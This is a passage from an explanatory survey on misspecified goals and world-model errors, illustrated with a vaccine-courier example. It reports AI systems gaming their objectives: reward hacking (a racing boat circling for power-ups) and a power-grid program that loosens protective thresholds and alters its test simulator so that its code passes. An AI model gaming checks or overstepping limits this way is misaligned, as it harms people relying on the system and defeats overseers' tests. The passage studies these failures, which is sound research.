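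Wang presents the better signals as feedback from the world that replaces the model's own uncertainty. But the lidar signal uses distances that the model predicts along each path, so the robot still relies on the model's predictions, though not on its estimate of their reliability. The collision predictor needs records of past collisions, which depot operators would rather not collect. Wang adds that disagreement penalties work better in smooth, fully observed tasks.

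### Acting only when the margin exceeds the error

Zhu and colleagues' Dual-Frontier rule compares a proposed action with a reference action, such as whatever the system would do anyway. It uses the margin

T = S − B − ξ

S is the predicted advantage of the proposal. B bounds the world model's error in this comparison, and ξ allows for the noise in estimating S from a limited number of model runs. The system acts on the proposal only if T is positive. If S exceeds ξ but B is too large, the proposal is promising but unproven, so the system keeps the reference action and gathers evidence. If S is no larger than ξ, it sets the proposal aside.

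Suppose the depot normally uses the motorway, and the program predicts that the back road is better by 0.08. With B = 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, T is 0.02, so the van takes the back road. If B is 0.10 instead, T is −0.03, and the van stays on the motorway while the depot looks for better data on the back road.

The system calculates B using calibration cases whose true advantages are known. For each case, it calculates how far the model's error exceeded a preliminary guess at that error. Given 99 cases and an accepted failure rate of 10%, it sorts these excesses, takes the 90th smallest and adds it to the preliminary guess for each new case to get B. The true error then exceeds B at most 10% of the time, provided that the new cases are like the calibration cases. If the depot calibrates in summer and roads ice over in winter, the guarantee no longer holds.

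The guarantee also covers all proposals together, not the accepted ones alone. If at most 10% of all proposals are both accepted and harmful, but the system accepts only 20% of proposals, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful. The optimizer's curse applies here too, since a proposal is more likely to pass if the model overrates it.

Zhu and colleagues have a stricter version for small worlds with a finite number of states. The system tests every state and action often enough to bound all the model's transition errors at once. The bound then holds for any later comparison, even one a search picked because it looked good. In a test with eight state-action pairs, 664 real trials supported 200 comparisons, while running new trials for each comparison took 350,400. With few trials, however, the bound can be so loose that the system accepts nothing.

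In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, accepting every predicted improvement caused harm in 5.10% of 11,520 requests. Requiring the advantage to exceed the error reduced the rate to 0.30%.

### The tool-use tests

Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on language models that call software tools. The agent wrote a function call in response to a request. A separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revised call and predicted the consequences. A rule then decided which call to use. A call counted as a success only if the functions and all their arguments matched the benchmark's answer. The table gives average success over three benchmarks (BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven) for two agents.

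| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the agent's own call | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always use the revision | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Use it if the world model is confident | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Use it if predicted risk is low | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Use it if repeated evaluations agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Use it if S is above 0 | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Dual-Frontier: use it if S − B − ξ is above 0 | 91.6% | 92.0% |

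With Llama, most of the gain over always using the revision came from simply comparing the two calls. Allowing for error added another seven percentage points.

The comparison favors Dual-Frontier in one respect, because Zhu and colleagues set aside 20% of each benchmark's requests, with their correct answers, to calibrate B. The rules based on confidence, risk and agreement used fixed thresholds, and might have done better if those had been set using the same answers. Correct answers are also harder to get in a working system than from a benchmark. The depot would have to find out what it would have delivered by each road on comparable days. Each test also involved a single choice between two calls, so the results don't show how the rule performs when a planner searches through thousands of long action sequences.

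A more serious problem is that the reported figures conflict. According to the paper, every rule was applied to the same revisions. On BFCL v4 with Llama, those revisions were right for 22.5% of requests. The confidence rule used 99.5% of the revisions and kept the agent's own call for the rest, so it could have succeeded on at most 23.0% of requests, but its reported success rate is 35.1%. Dual-Frontier kept the agent's own call for 44.4% of requests. Even if all those calls were right and it used every correct revision, its success rate could be at most 66.9%, but the paper reports 78.1%. Either the rules weren't all applied to the same revisions or some figures are wrong.

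The paper is a preprint under review, so reviewers may still resolve this. Until then, the 91.6% figure is weak evidence for how much the rule helps. The argument for the rule is based on the inequality between margins and errors, which doesn't depend on these tests.

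## What does a badly stated goal do to the ranking?

Correcting for prediction errors helps only if the program scores results by the right goal. The stated goal is the one somebody gave the program, and the intended goal is what that person wanted. If the two differ, a program with perfect predictions can still choose the wrong action. But two goals that look different can still put the actions in the same order.

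### Different goals, same ranking

Rescaling all the utilities or shifting them by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, and plans with several steps allow another harmless change. Programs that plan this way often use a reward function, which gives a number to each step, and they value a plan by the sum of its rewards. Programmers sometimes add bonuses for progress to guide a program that would otherwise earn nothing until the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

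γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is below 1 if later rewards count for less.

Suppose each of the courier's roads has a halfway stop. The stop on the back road has a potential of 0.5, the one on the motorway has 0.2, and the depot and every possible end of the trip have 0. With γ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Road | First step | Second step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
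| Back road | 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Motorway | 0 + 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.80 |

The van loses on leaving the stop exactly what it gained on arriving, so the totals don't change. On a longer trip, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel in the same way.

If the van earns a bonus of 0.5 every time it arrives at the halfway stop and loses nothing when it leaves, the program can collect more by driving in and out than by delivering vaccine. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that, like this one, don't come from a potential.

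*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a similar mistake, giving a small reward to something useful only as a means. Reaching the real goal earns M, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can try again. The faulty reward function also gives M/20 for every step spent at the means. If a full cycle takes 100 steps, pursuing the real goal earns only about M/100 per step, so an agent that maximizes its average reward stays at the means forever. The depot would make this mistake if it rewarded the program for holding the key to the gate.

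Redistributing reward among the possible results of a step is also harmless if the expected value stays the same, but only in a particular environment. Suppose the depot stops giving the back road 1 for an on-time delivery and 0.7 for a late one, and gives it 0.88 either way. With a 0.6 chance of arriving on time, the expected value is 0.88 under both. If rain cuts that chance to 0.3, the original utilities give 0.79, while the new ones still give 0.88. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by positive rescaling, potential-based bonuses and this kind of redistribution.

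A badly stated goal can put the right action first and still rank the others wrongly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

### When the goal leaves something out

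Suppose the back road poses a risk to pedestrians that lowers its value by 0.10, from 0.88 to 0.78. The motorway, at 0.80, should then rank first. A program whose stated goal covers only delivery still gives the back road 0.88 and sends the van that way, even if its world model predicts the risk perfectly, because the goal doesn't use that prediction.

The omitted cost is 0.10, but the regret is only 0.02 because the motorway is only slightly better than the back road. An omitted cost below 0.08 would not have changed the ranking. As with prediction errors, only the difference between the actions' omitted costs affects the ranking. If the motorway also carried an omitted risk worth 0.03, its value would be 0.77 and the back road would be the right choice again.

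People can leave things out of a goal because their model of the world differs from the program's. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats a goal as misstated when the resulting behavior doesn't meet the user's expectations, and lists the user's false beliefs about the system among the causes. For example, a depot manager who thinks the program never uses the back road has no reason to mention the people who walk along it.

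With only three actions to choose from, the program can do limited harm to pedestrians. It can do more if it also chooses the van's speed, because it will keep trading safety for time as long as there is time to save. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of trade in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a person and a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The stated goal includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot keeps changing the world until it can't score any higher on the stated goal.

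They first prove that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal mentions.

Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the stated goal includes only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7.

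| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Stated goal | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The stated goal's value keeps rising, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. At first the system improves two neglected attributes with little loss in the others. Later it gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and quality.

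Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any fixed goal that leaves out an attribute then eventually takes true utility below any given level. The loss is milder in the recommender example. Negative scores would use up resources too, since their squares are positive, so the system stops at zero. The theorem also assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources for something else, which is not always the case. For example, if the safest road is also the fastest, leaving safety out of the goal does no harm.

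One remedy is to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed, so that every gain in the stated goal is a real gain. In the recommender example, this would also prevent any improvement, because the other two attributes can improve only with resources that now go to diversity and well-being. Holding many attributes fixed is also hard when nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to keep revising the goal so that it always includes the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start, these are revenue and quality, which add 0.5 each, compared with about 0.07 for each of the other two. When all four scores reach 5, the rates are equal and the designer stops the robot at a utility of 20. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't waste the resources it frees. If it may waste them, switching it off at once gives the best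 available guarantee.

### Wrong trade-offs

Omitting pedestrians is the same as giving them a weight of zero. A goal can also include everything that matters but with the wrong weights. The next table varies the cost of the pedestrian risk in the stated goal. The true cost is still 0.10.

| Stated cost of the risk | Stated value of back road | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 | back road, motorway, waiting |
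| 0.04 | 0.84 | back road, motorway, waiting |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | motorway, back road, waiting |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | motorway, waiting, back road |

Even if the goal mentions pedestrians, the program makes the wrong first choice when the stated penalty is 0.04. A penalty of 0.25 is further from the true value but still leads to the right first choice. That error affects the result only when the motorway closes, because the program then waits and gets 0.70 when it could have had 0.78.

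*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this kind of error misweighting and gives the example of a traffic system that should balance commuting time against acceleration, which increases carbon emissions. It distinguishes misweighting from errors of scope, where the goal measures the right thing in too few places. If a city monitors speeds only on highways, for instance, its traffic system can meet the goal by pushing congestion onto local streets.

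### Goals the world model can't express

Even the right weight for pedestrian risk can't improve the ranking if the world model doesn't represent pedestrians. Similarly, the model that forecast only arrival times was no help once the clinic rejected warm vaccine, because it didn't predict temperature.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a related problem that can appear when learning changes an agent's ontology, the set of things and states that its world model uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms may no longer be clearly defined objects. In that case, the old definition doesn't assign a utility to any state, so the agent predicts better than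 before but can't rank its actions until somebody translates the goal into the terms of the new model.

De Blanc's method uses a translation φ to turn each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of its translation. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The program uses KL divergence to measure the mismatch between predictions about what actions do and what the agent's sensors report.

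He tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five places. The best translation from ten runs of the search gives the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other place 0, as one would hope.

The ends of the corridor were easy to match because the agent's sensors can tell when it is at one, but the middle is less clear. The translation treats the new third place as about equally likely to be the old second or the old third. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old second place from the left, the new second place would be worth 1 and the new third place about 0.5. The structure of the two models doesn't settle whether the person who set the goal would agree with these values. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

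The programmers could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about the world, not the agent's sensors. A program whose goal is a signature on the delivery form might get the signature without delivering anything.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes that a program instead infer a person's utility function from what its world model has learned about that person. The function would apply directly to the model's internal states and improve as the model did. But the paper acknowledges that those states may divide up the world very differently from how people do. Because the method also favors utility functions that are simple in the model's own terms, the program could choose a strange one.

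### Hackable goals

A boat in a racing game once spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. AI researchers call this reward hacking: the system does well by the stated goal, or proxy, and badly by the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when it is possible. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under one goal and J₂ its value under the other. The two goals are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

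J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

So a single pair of policies that the goals rank in opposite orders is enough. Ties don't count.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the stated goal rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it misses some differences between sets of rooms but never reverses their intended order. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a goal that counts all rooms equally causes no reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same goal wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

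Over all policies, agreement is far harder to achieve, because policies can include random choices. Suppose the omitted pedestrian risk is only 0.05, so the back road is really worth 0.83. The stated and intended goals both rank the back road first, the motorway second and waiting last. Now let the program take the back road with probability q and wait otherwise. The values of this lottery are

stated: 0.70 + 0.18q

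intended: 0.70 + 0.13q

If q is 0.66, the lottery has a stated value of 0.819 and a true value of 0.786. It therefore ranks above the motorway, at 0.80, under the stated goal but below it under the intended goal. Some lottery will produce a reversal like this unless the gaps between the actions' values are in the same proportions under both goals.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two goals are unhackable over all policies, then either they rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. The same holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. But for any finite set of policies, such as those that never randomize, every goal is unhackable with respect to at least one other goal that ranks the policies differently and doesn't rank them all equally.

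The definition is very strict because it counts reversals of any size and includes policies that no program is likely to find. For instance, a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty scores low on a goal about washing dishes, but a robot learning to wash dishes won't find that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition may be too strict, and note that hackable goals don't always lead to hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, optimizing the stated goal led to hacking in five of the nine settings tested.

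*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition. It starts from a base policy, such as what people do now, and considers stated goals that correlate with the intended goal under that policy. Such a stated goal is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it scores lower than the base policy on the intended goal. With the pedestrian risk at 0.10, if the depot now uses all three actions equally often, its average true value is 0.76. The stated goal picks the back road, worth 0.78, so this isn't reward hacking, even though the motorway would be better. If the depot instead takes the motorway on 90% of days and splits the rest evenly between the other two actions, its average is 0.794. Picking the back road is then reward hacking, because 0.78 is below that average.

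*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that, under its assumptions, its corrected reward functions aren't hackable. A system using them therefore does no worse than the reference policy, but it can still rank many other policies wrongly.

### Measuring the distance between goals

The average difference between two goals' numbers is a poor measure of how differently they rank actions. Multiplying the courier's utilities by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the ranking the same. Multiplying the original utilities by 0.001 for one goal and by −0.001 for another gives nearly equal numbers but opposite rankings.

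Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, avoids both problems. It first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes potential-based bonuses. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a sample of possible steps. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. For the courier's single choice, the same formula can compare the stated values (0.88, 0.80 and 0.70) with the true ones (0.78, 0.80 and 0.70). Their correlation is about 0.80, which gives a distance of about 0.32.

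A small EPIC distance limits the regret from following the policy that is best for the wrong goal. The regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards. K depends on how well the sample covers the steps that the two best policies would take, and is large if they often take steps that the sample rarely contains. Even with K = 1, rewards of about 1 and γ = 0.95, a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of 3.2.

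EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it can compare goals before anyone knows where the system will operate. But it may also compare rewards for steps that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function gives unreliable numbers for such steps because they are outside its training data.

STARC measures distance within one environment. It also removes differences that come from redistributing reward among the possible results of a step, and it rescales both reward functions to the same size before comparing them. The distance is zero exactly when the two goals rank all policies alike. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, so a large distance means some policy change that looks good by one goal is bad by the other. Gleave and colleagues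 point out that no distance can give a lower limit in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC can give one because its calculation uses the environment.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a matching version of STARC. The exact distance is harder to trust in larger environments, where a program has to estimate it from samples. In a simulated arm task, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between a goal and a version of it that differed only by potential-based bonuses, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for the opposite goal was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the two correctly.

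### Small average error, large regret

Many systems learn their goals from examples or ratings, and a learned goal can match nearly all of its data and still lead to a very bad choice. Suppose the depot learns utilities from 1,000 past deliveries, one of which went to the wrong clinic. The learned utilities are correct except that this delivery gets 2 instead of 0, so the average error is only 0.002. But a program that has the option of delivering to the wrong clinic will choose it every time, with a regret of 0.88.

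Gleave and colleagues built a goal of this kind, called Mirage, for a simulated maze. It matches the true goal everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, which it rewards more than the real target. They measured its EPIC distance from the true goal using steps from random movement, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained a policy on each goal and scored it by its return under the true goal, with returns closer to zero being better.

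| Goal used for training | Distance × 1,000, random | Distance × 1,000, expert | Distance × 1,000, mixture | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True goal | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On steps taken at random or by the expert, Mirage looked closer to the true goal than either learned goal did, but the policy trained on it did far worse. Few of those steps were near the false target, because random movement rarely got that far and the expert, unlike a policy trained on Mirage, had no reason to go there. The mixture exposed the problem because it often got around the wall and then wandered. For the goals that the four learning methods produced, a larger distance from the true goal did go with a lower return.

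Errors can also run through all the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward learned from people's preferences as

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

where q is how acceptable a result really is, s is an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward, and α is the weight on what matters. The paper's appendix constructs a case in which the reward seems to predict acceptability during training, but training a system on it makes acceptable results less common.

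Under this formula, such a goal reverses a ranking when the worse action's lead in s, multiplied by 1 − α, is greater than the better action's lead in q, multiplied by α. Suppose clinic staff rate deliveries partly by how cheerful the driver is, α is 0.7, and drivers on the back road score 0.1 higher for cheerfulness. The motorway's true lead of 0.02 counts for 0.014 in the learned goal, and the back road's lead in cheerfulness counts for 0.03, so the back road ranks first.

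## Do better predictions help when the goal is wrong?

More accurate predictions bring a system closer to choosing the action that ranks highest under its stated goal. This helps or does harm depending on whether that action serves the intended goal better or worse than what the system would otherwise have done.

Suppose the depot has left the risk to pedestrians out of the program's goal, and the world model gives the motorway a 0.90 chance of success when the true chance is 0.80. The program compares 0.90 for the motorway with 0.88 for the back road and takes the motorway. This is the right choice because the risk to pedestrians lowers the back road's true value to 0.78. Correcting the motorway's figure to 0.80 makes the program switch to the back road, with a regret of 0.02.

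The errors cancel because they push the same margin in opposite directions. In the program's calculation, the motorway's lead over the back road is

true lead + prediction error + goal error = 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.02

Correcting only the prediction changes the lead to −0.08. Correcting only the goal raises it to 0.12, which keeps the motorway first.

The depot can't count on such luck, since an error of 0.10 in the other direction would have kept the back road ranked first. Accurate predictions are still better than none here, because taking the back road is better than picking an action at random.

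A prediction error can help even when the goal is right. Zhu and colleagues point out that it may accidentally make up for a weakness in how an agent searches or chooses.

### Goodhart's law

Considering more actions has a similar effect to predicting better, because both move the choice towards the top of the stated ranking. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it their target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens.

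| Form | Example at the depot | Effect of better prediction or wider search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Ratings reward good deliveries but also cheerful drivers | Deliveries improve, but by less than the ratings |
| Extremal | Faster trips are better at ordinary speeds but dangerous at very high ones | The program finds ways to reach dangerous speeds |
| Causal | A signed form usually means that the vaccine arrived | The program finds ways to get a signature without a delivery |
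| Adversarial | A haulage firm learns that the program rewards early reported arrivals | The program gives more work to a firm that reports false times |

In the regressional case, searching more options can keep leading to better choices. Suppose the true values of routes and the errors in their scores are independent and both follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring route of 10 has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. With 1,000 routes, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the wider search finds a better route on average, even though half of the winner's score is error.

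Rare, very large errors change this. Suppose the score is exact for most routes, but one route in 1,000 gets 100 points too many because a faulty gate sensor records the same delivery repeatedly. The world model predicts everything correctly, including what the sensor will record.

| Routes searched | Chance of including a faulty score | Average true value of the top route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
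| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |

Searching 100 routes is better than searching 10, but searching 1,000 is worse than either, because the program then usually finds a route with a faulty score and picks it regardless of its true value.

Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, behave in a similar way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied their effect on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving away from its original version, as measured by KL divergence, to stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

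Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. But if they have heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the original model.

The penalty fails because a policy can raise its average score a lot while diverging little from the original. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², whatever the answer's true value. An error above 10,000 then has a chance of one in 100 million. A policy that raises this chance to 1% has a KL divergence of about 0.13 from the original, but its average score rises by about 200. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000,000 to 0.1% takes a divergence of 0.02 and adds about 2,000 to the average score. Neither change improves the answers. If the errors followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence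 of 0.13 could raise the average error by no more than about 0.5.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

### Experiments with learned goals

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far one can optimize against a learned reward before the results get worse. Using human judges would have required a very large number of judgments, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

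They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell as the answers moved away from those of the original model. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4, and returns to its starting level when the divergence reaches about 55.

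This also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. The same formula fitted well with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape. Such training tends to exploit the length of answers, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

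Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

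where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Ten times as much data justifies increasing K by only about 2.3.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for this formula. The pattern persisted when noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

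The proof also helps explain when the true reward falls. It uses a proxy that scores each answer by its average true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against such a proxy can't lower the expected true reward, for the same reason that picking the highest correctly shrunk estimate doesn't lead to disappointment. Limited data alone therefore produces a plateau, and the true reward declines only if the proxy rates some answers higher than its data justify. In all these experiments, the gold model stood in for the people whose goal mattered, so the experiments don't measure how far that model departs from what people want.

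### When a capable system has the wrong goal

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a fixed goal becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. In one of their examples, a program that maintains a power grid's software has the goal of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. A program that made random changes would probably never get one accepted.

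They ask how much information about the intended goal a stated goal must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. Under their assumptions, the answer is at least

(1/p) · D(v ‖ u)

Here v is the lowest value that counts as safe, and u is roughly the value that results from maximizing a goal unrelated to what people want. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u, and p is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

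If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect p to be tiny because they treat an outcome as a complete history of the agent's observations, and any one history is rarely achievable.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which isn't true of real goals. A clinic that rejects vaccine stored at 30 degrees, for example, will also reject it at 31. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement stays just as large. But their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally achievable in any given environment. This rules out the main advantage of a broad goal such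 as "cold vaccine at the clinic by noon", which is that a van can still achieve it when most of the ways to do so are unavailable.

They also prove Goldilocks' law, that a small amount of optimization can be better than none. However tight the limit on how much information the stated goal can contain, some goal within that limit, optimized to some level, improves on the best policy chosen without information. This requires only that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The law doesn't provide a way to find the right level.

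A wrong goal can also do very little harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use two reference values to distinguish poor results from catastrophic ones. One is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The other is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is usually far lower. They describe catastrophe as the agent undoing benefits that people have already created. Suppose that without the program the depot would wait for the other van, which has a value of 0.70. The back road's true value of 0.78 is then a poor result compared with 0.80, but it is still better than not having the program.

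### Can behavior show which part failed?

When the depot sees its van on the back road, it can't tell what went wrong. The program may predict everything correctly but have a goal that ignores pedestrians, or it may have the right goal but a world model that gives the motorway only a 0.75 chance, which makes the back road look better at 0.78. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, warns against automatically blaming the goal, because the fault may lie in learning, execution or an interaction between them.

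The depot can test which of these two explanations is right by giving the program a verified figure of 0.80 for the motorway. The program will switch to the motorway if it has the right goal, but stay on the back road if it ignores pedestrians.

Without such a test, even unlimited records may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a simpler problem, in which the goal is known to be right and the fault lies either in the world model or in the decision rule, the way the agent searches and chooses. They split the total loss R into two parts:

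R = A + W

A is the loss that would remain if the same agent planned with a perfect world model. W is the rest, which comes from errors in the world model.

The proof uses the earlier agent, whose world model predicts that every action will fail. In the road example, the farm track always fails and the hill road always succeeds, but the program's search leaves out the hill road. The program predicts failure on both the farm track and the motorway and breaks the tie by taking the farm track, so each delivery fails as predicted.

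If the motorway would always have succeeded, a perfect model would have prevented the whole loss, so W is 1 and A is 0. If the motorway would always have failed, a perfect model wouldn't have helped, so W is 0 and A is 1. A success rate of 0.6 gives a W of 0.6 and an A of 0.4. No van ever took the motorway, so the records are the same in every case. Any method of estimating A from them is therefore off by at least 0.5 in some case. Reading the program's code and its world model doesn't help either, because the missing fact is the motorway's actual success rate.

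The depot could learn that fact from repeated trips on the motorway. It could also run the same planner with an accurate world model and compare the results. If each delivery is worth between 0 and 1, 1,000 trials with each model would estimate W to within about 0.10 with at least 95% confidence. In simulated tests on 400 pairs of cases with identical records, targeted trials raised the accuracy of attribution from 50.25%, about the same as guessing, to 100%.

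The problem is harder when the goal is unknown too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns it into behavior. Many pairs produce the same behavior. For a driver who always takes the back road, these four all fit:

| Goal | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| Deliver the vaccine well | Chooses the best action for the goal |
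| Deliver the vaccine badly | Chooses the worst action for the goal |
| None | Takes the back road whatever the goal |
| Take the back road | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the driver in more situations doesn't show which pair is correct, because similar pairs fit any list of what someone would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't show which pair is correct either. Every pair has to reproduce the behavior, and the last two rows of the table add almost nothing to a description of that behavior. An account of somebody's real aims and biases has to specify much more. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the description, so simplicity can't separate the first two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are complex, but they don't prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on the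 programming language used for the description.

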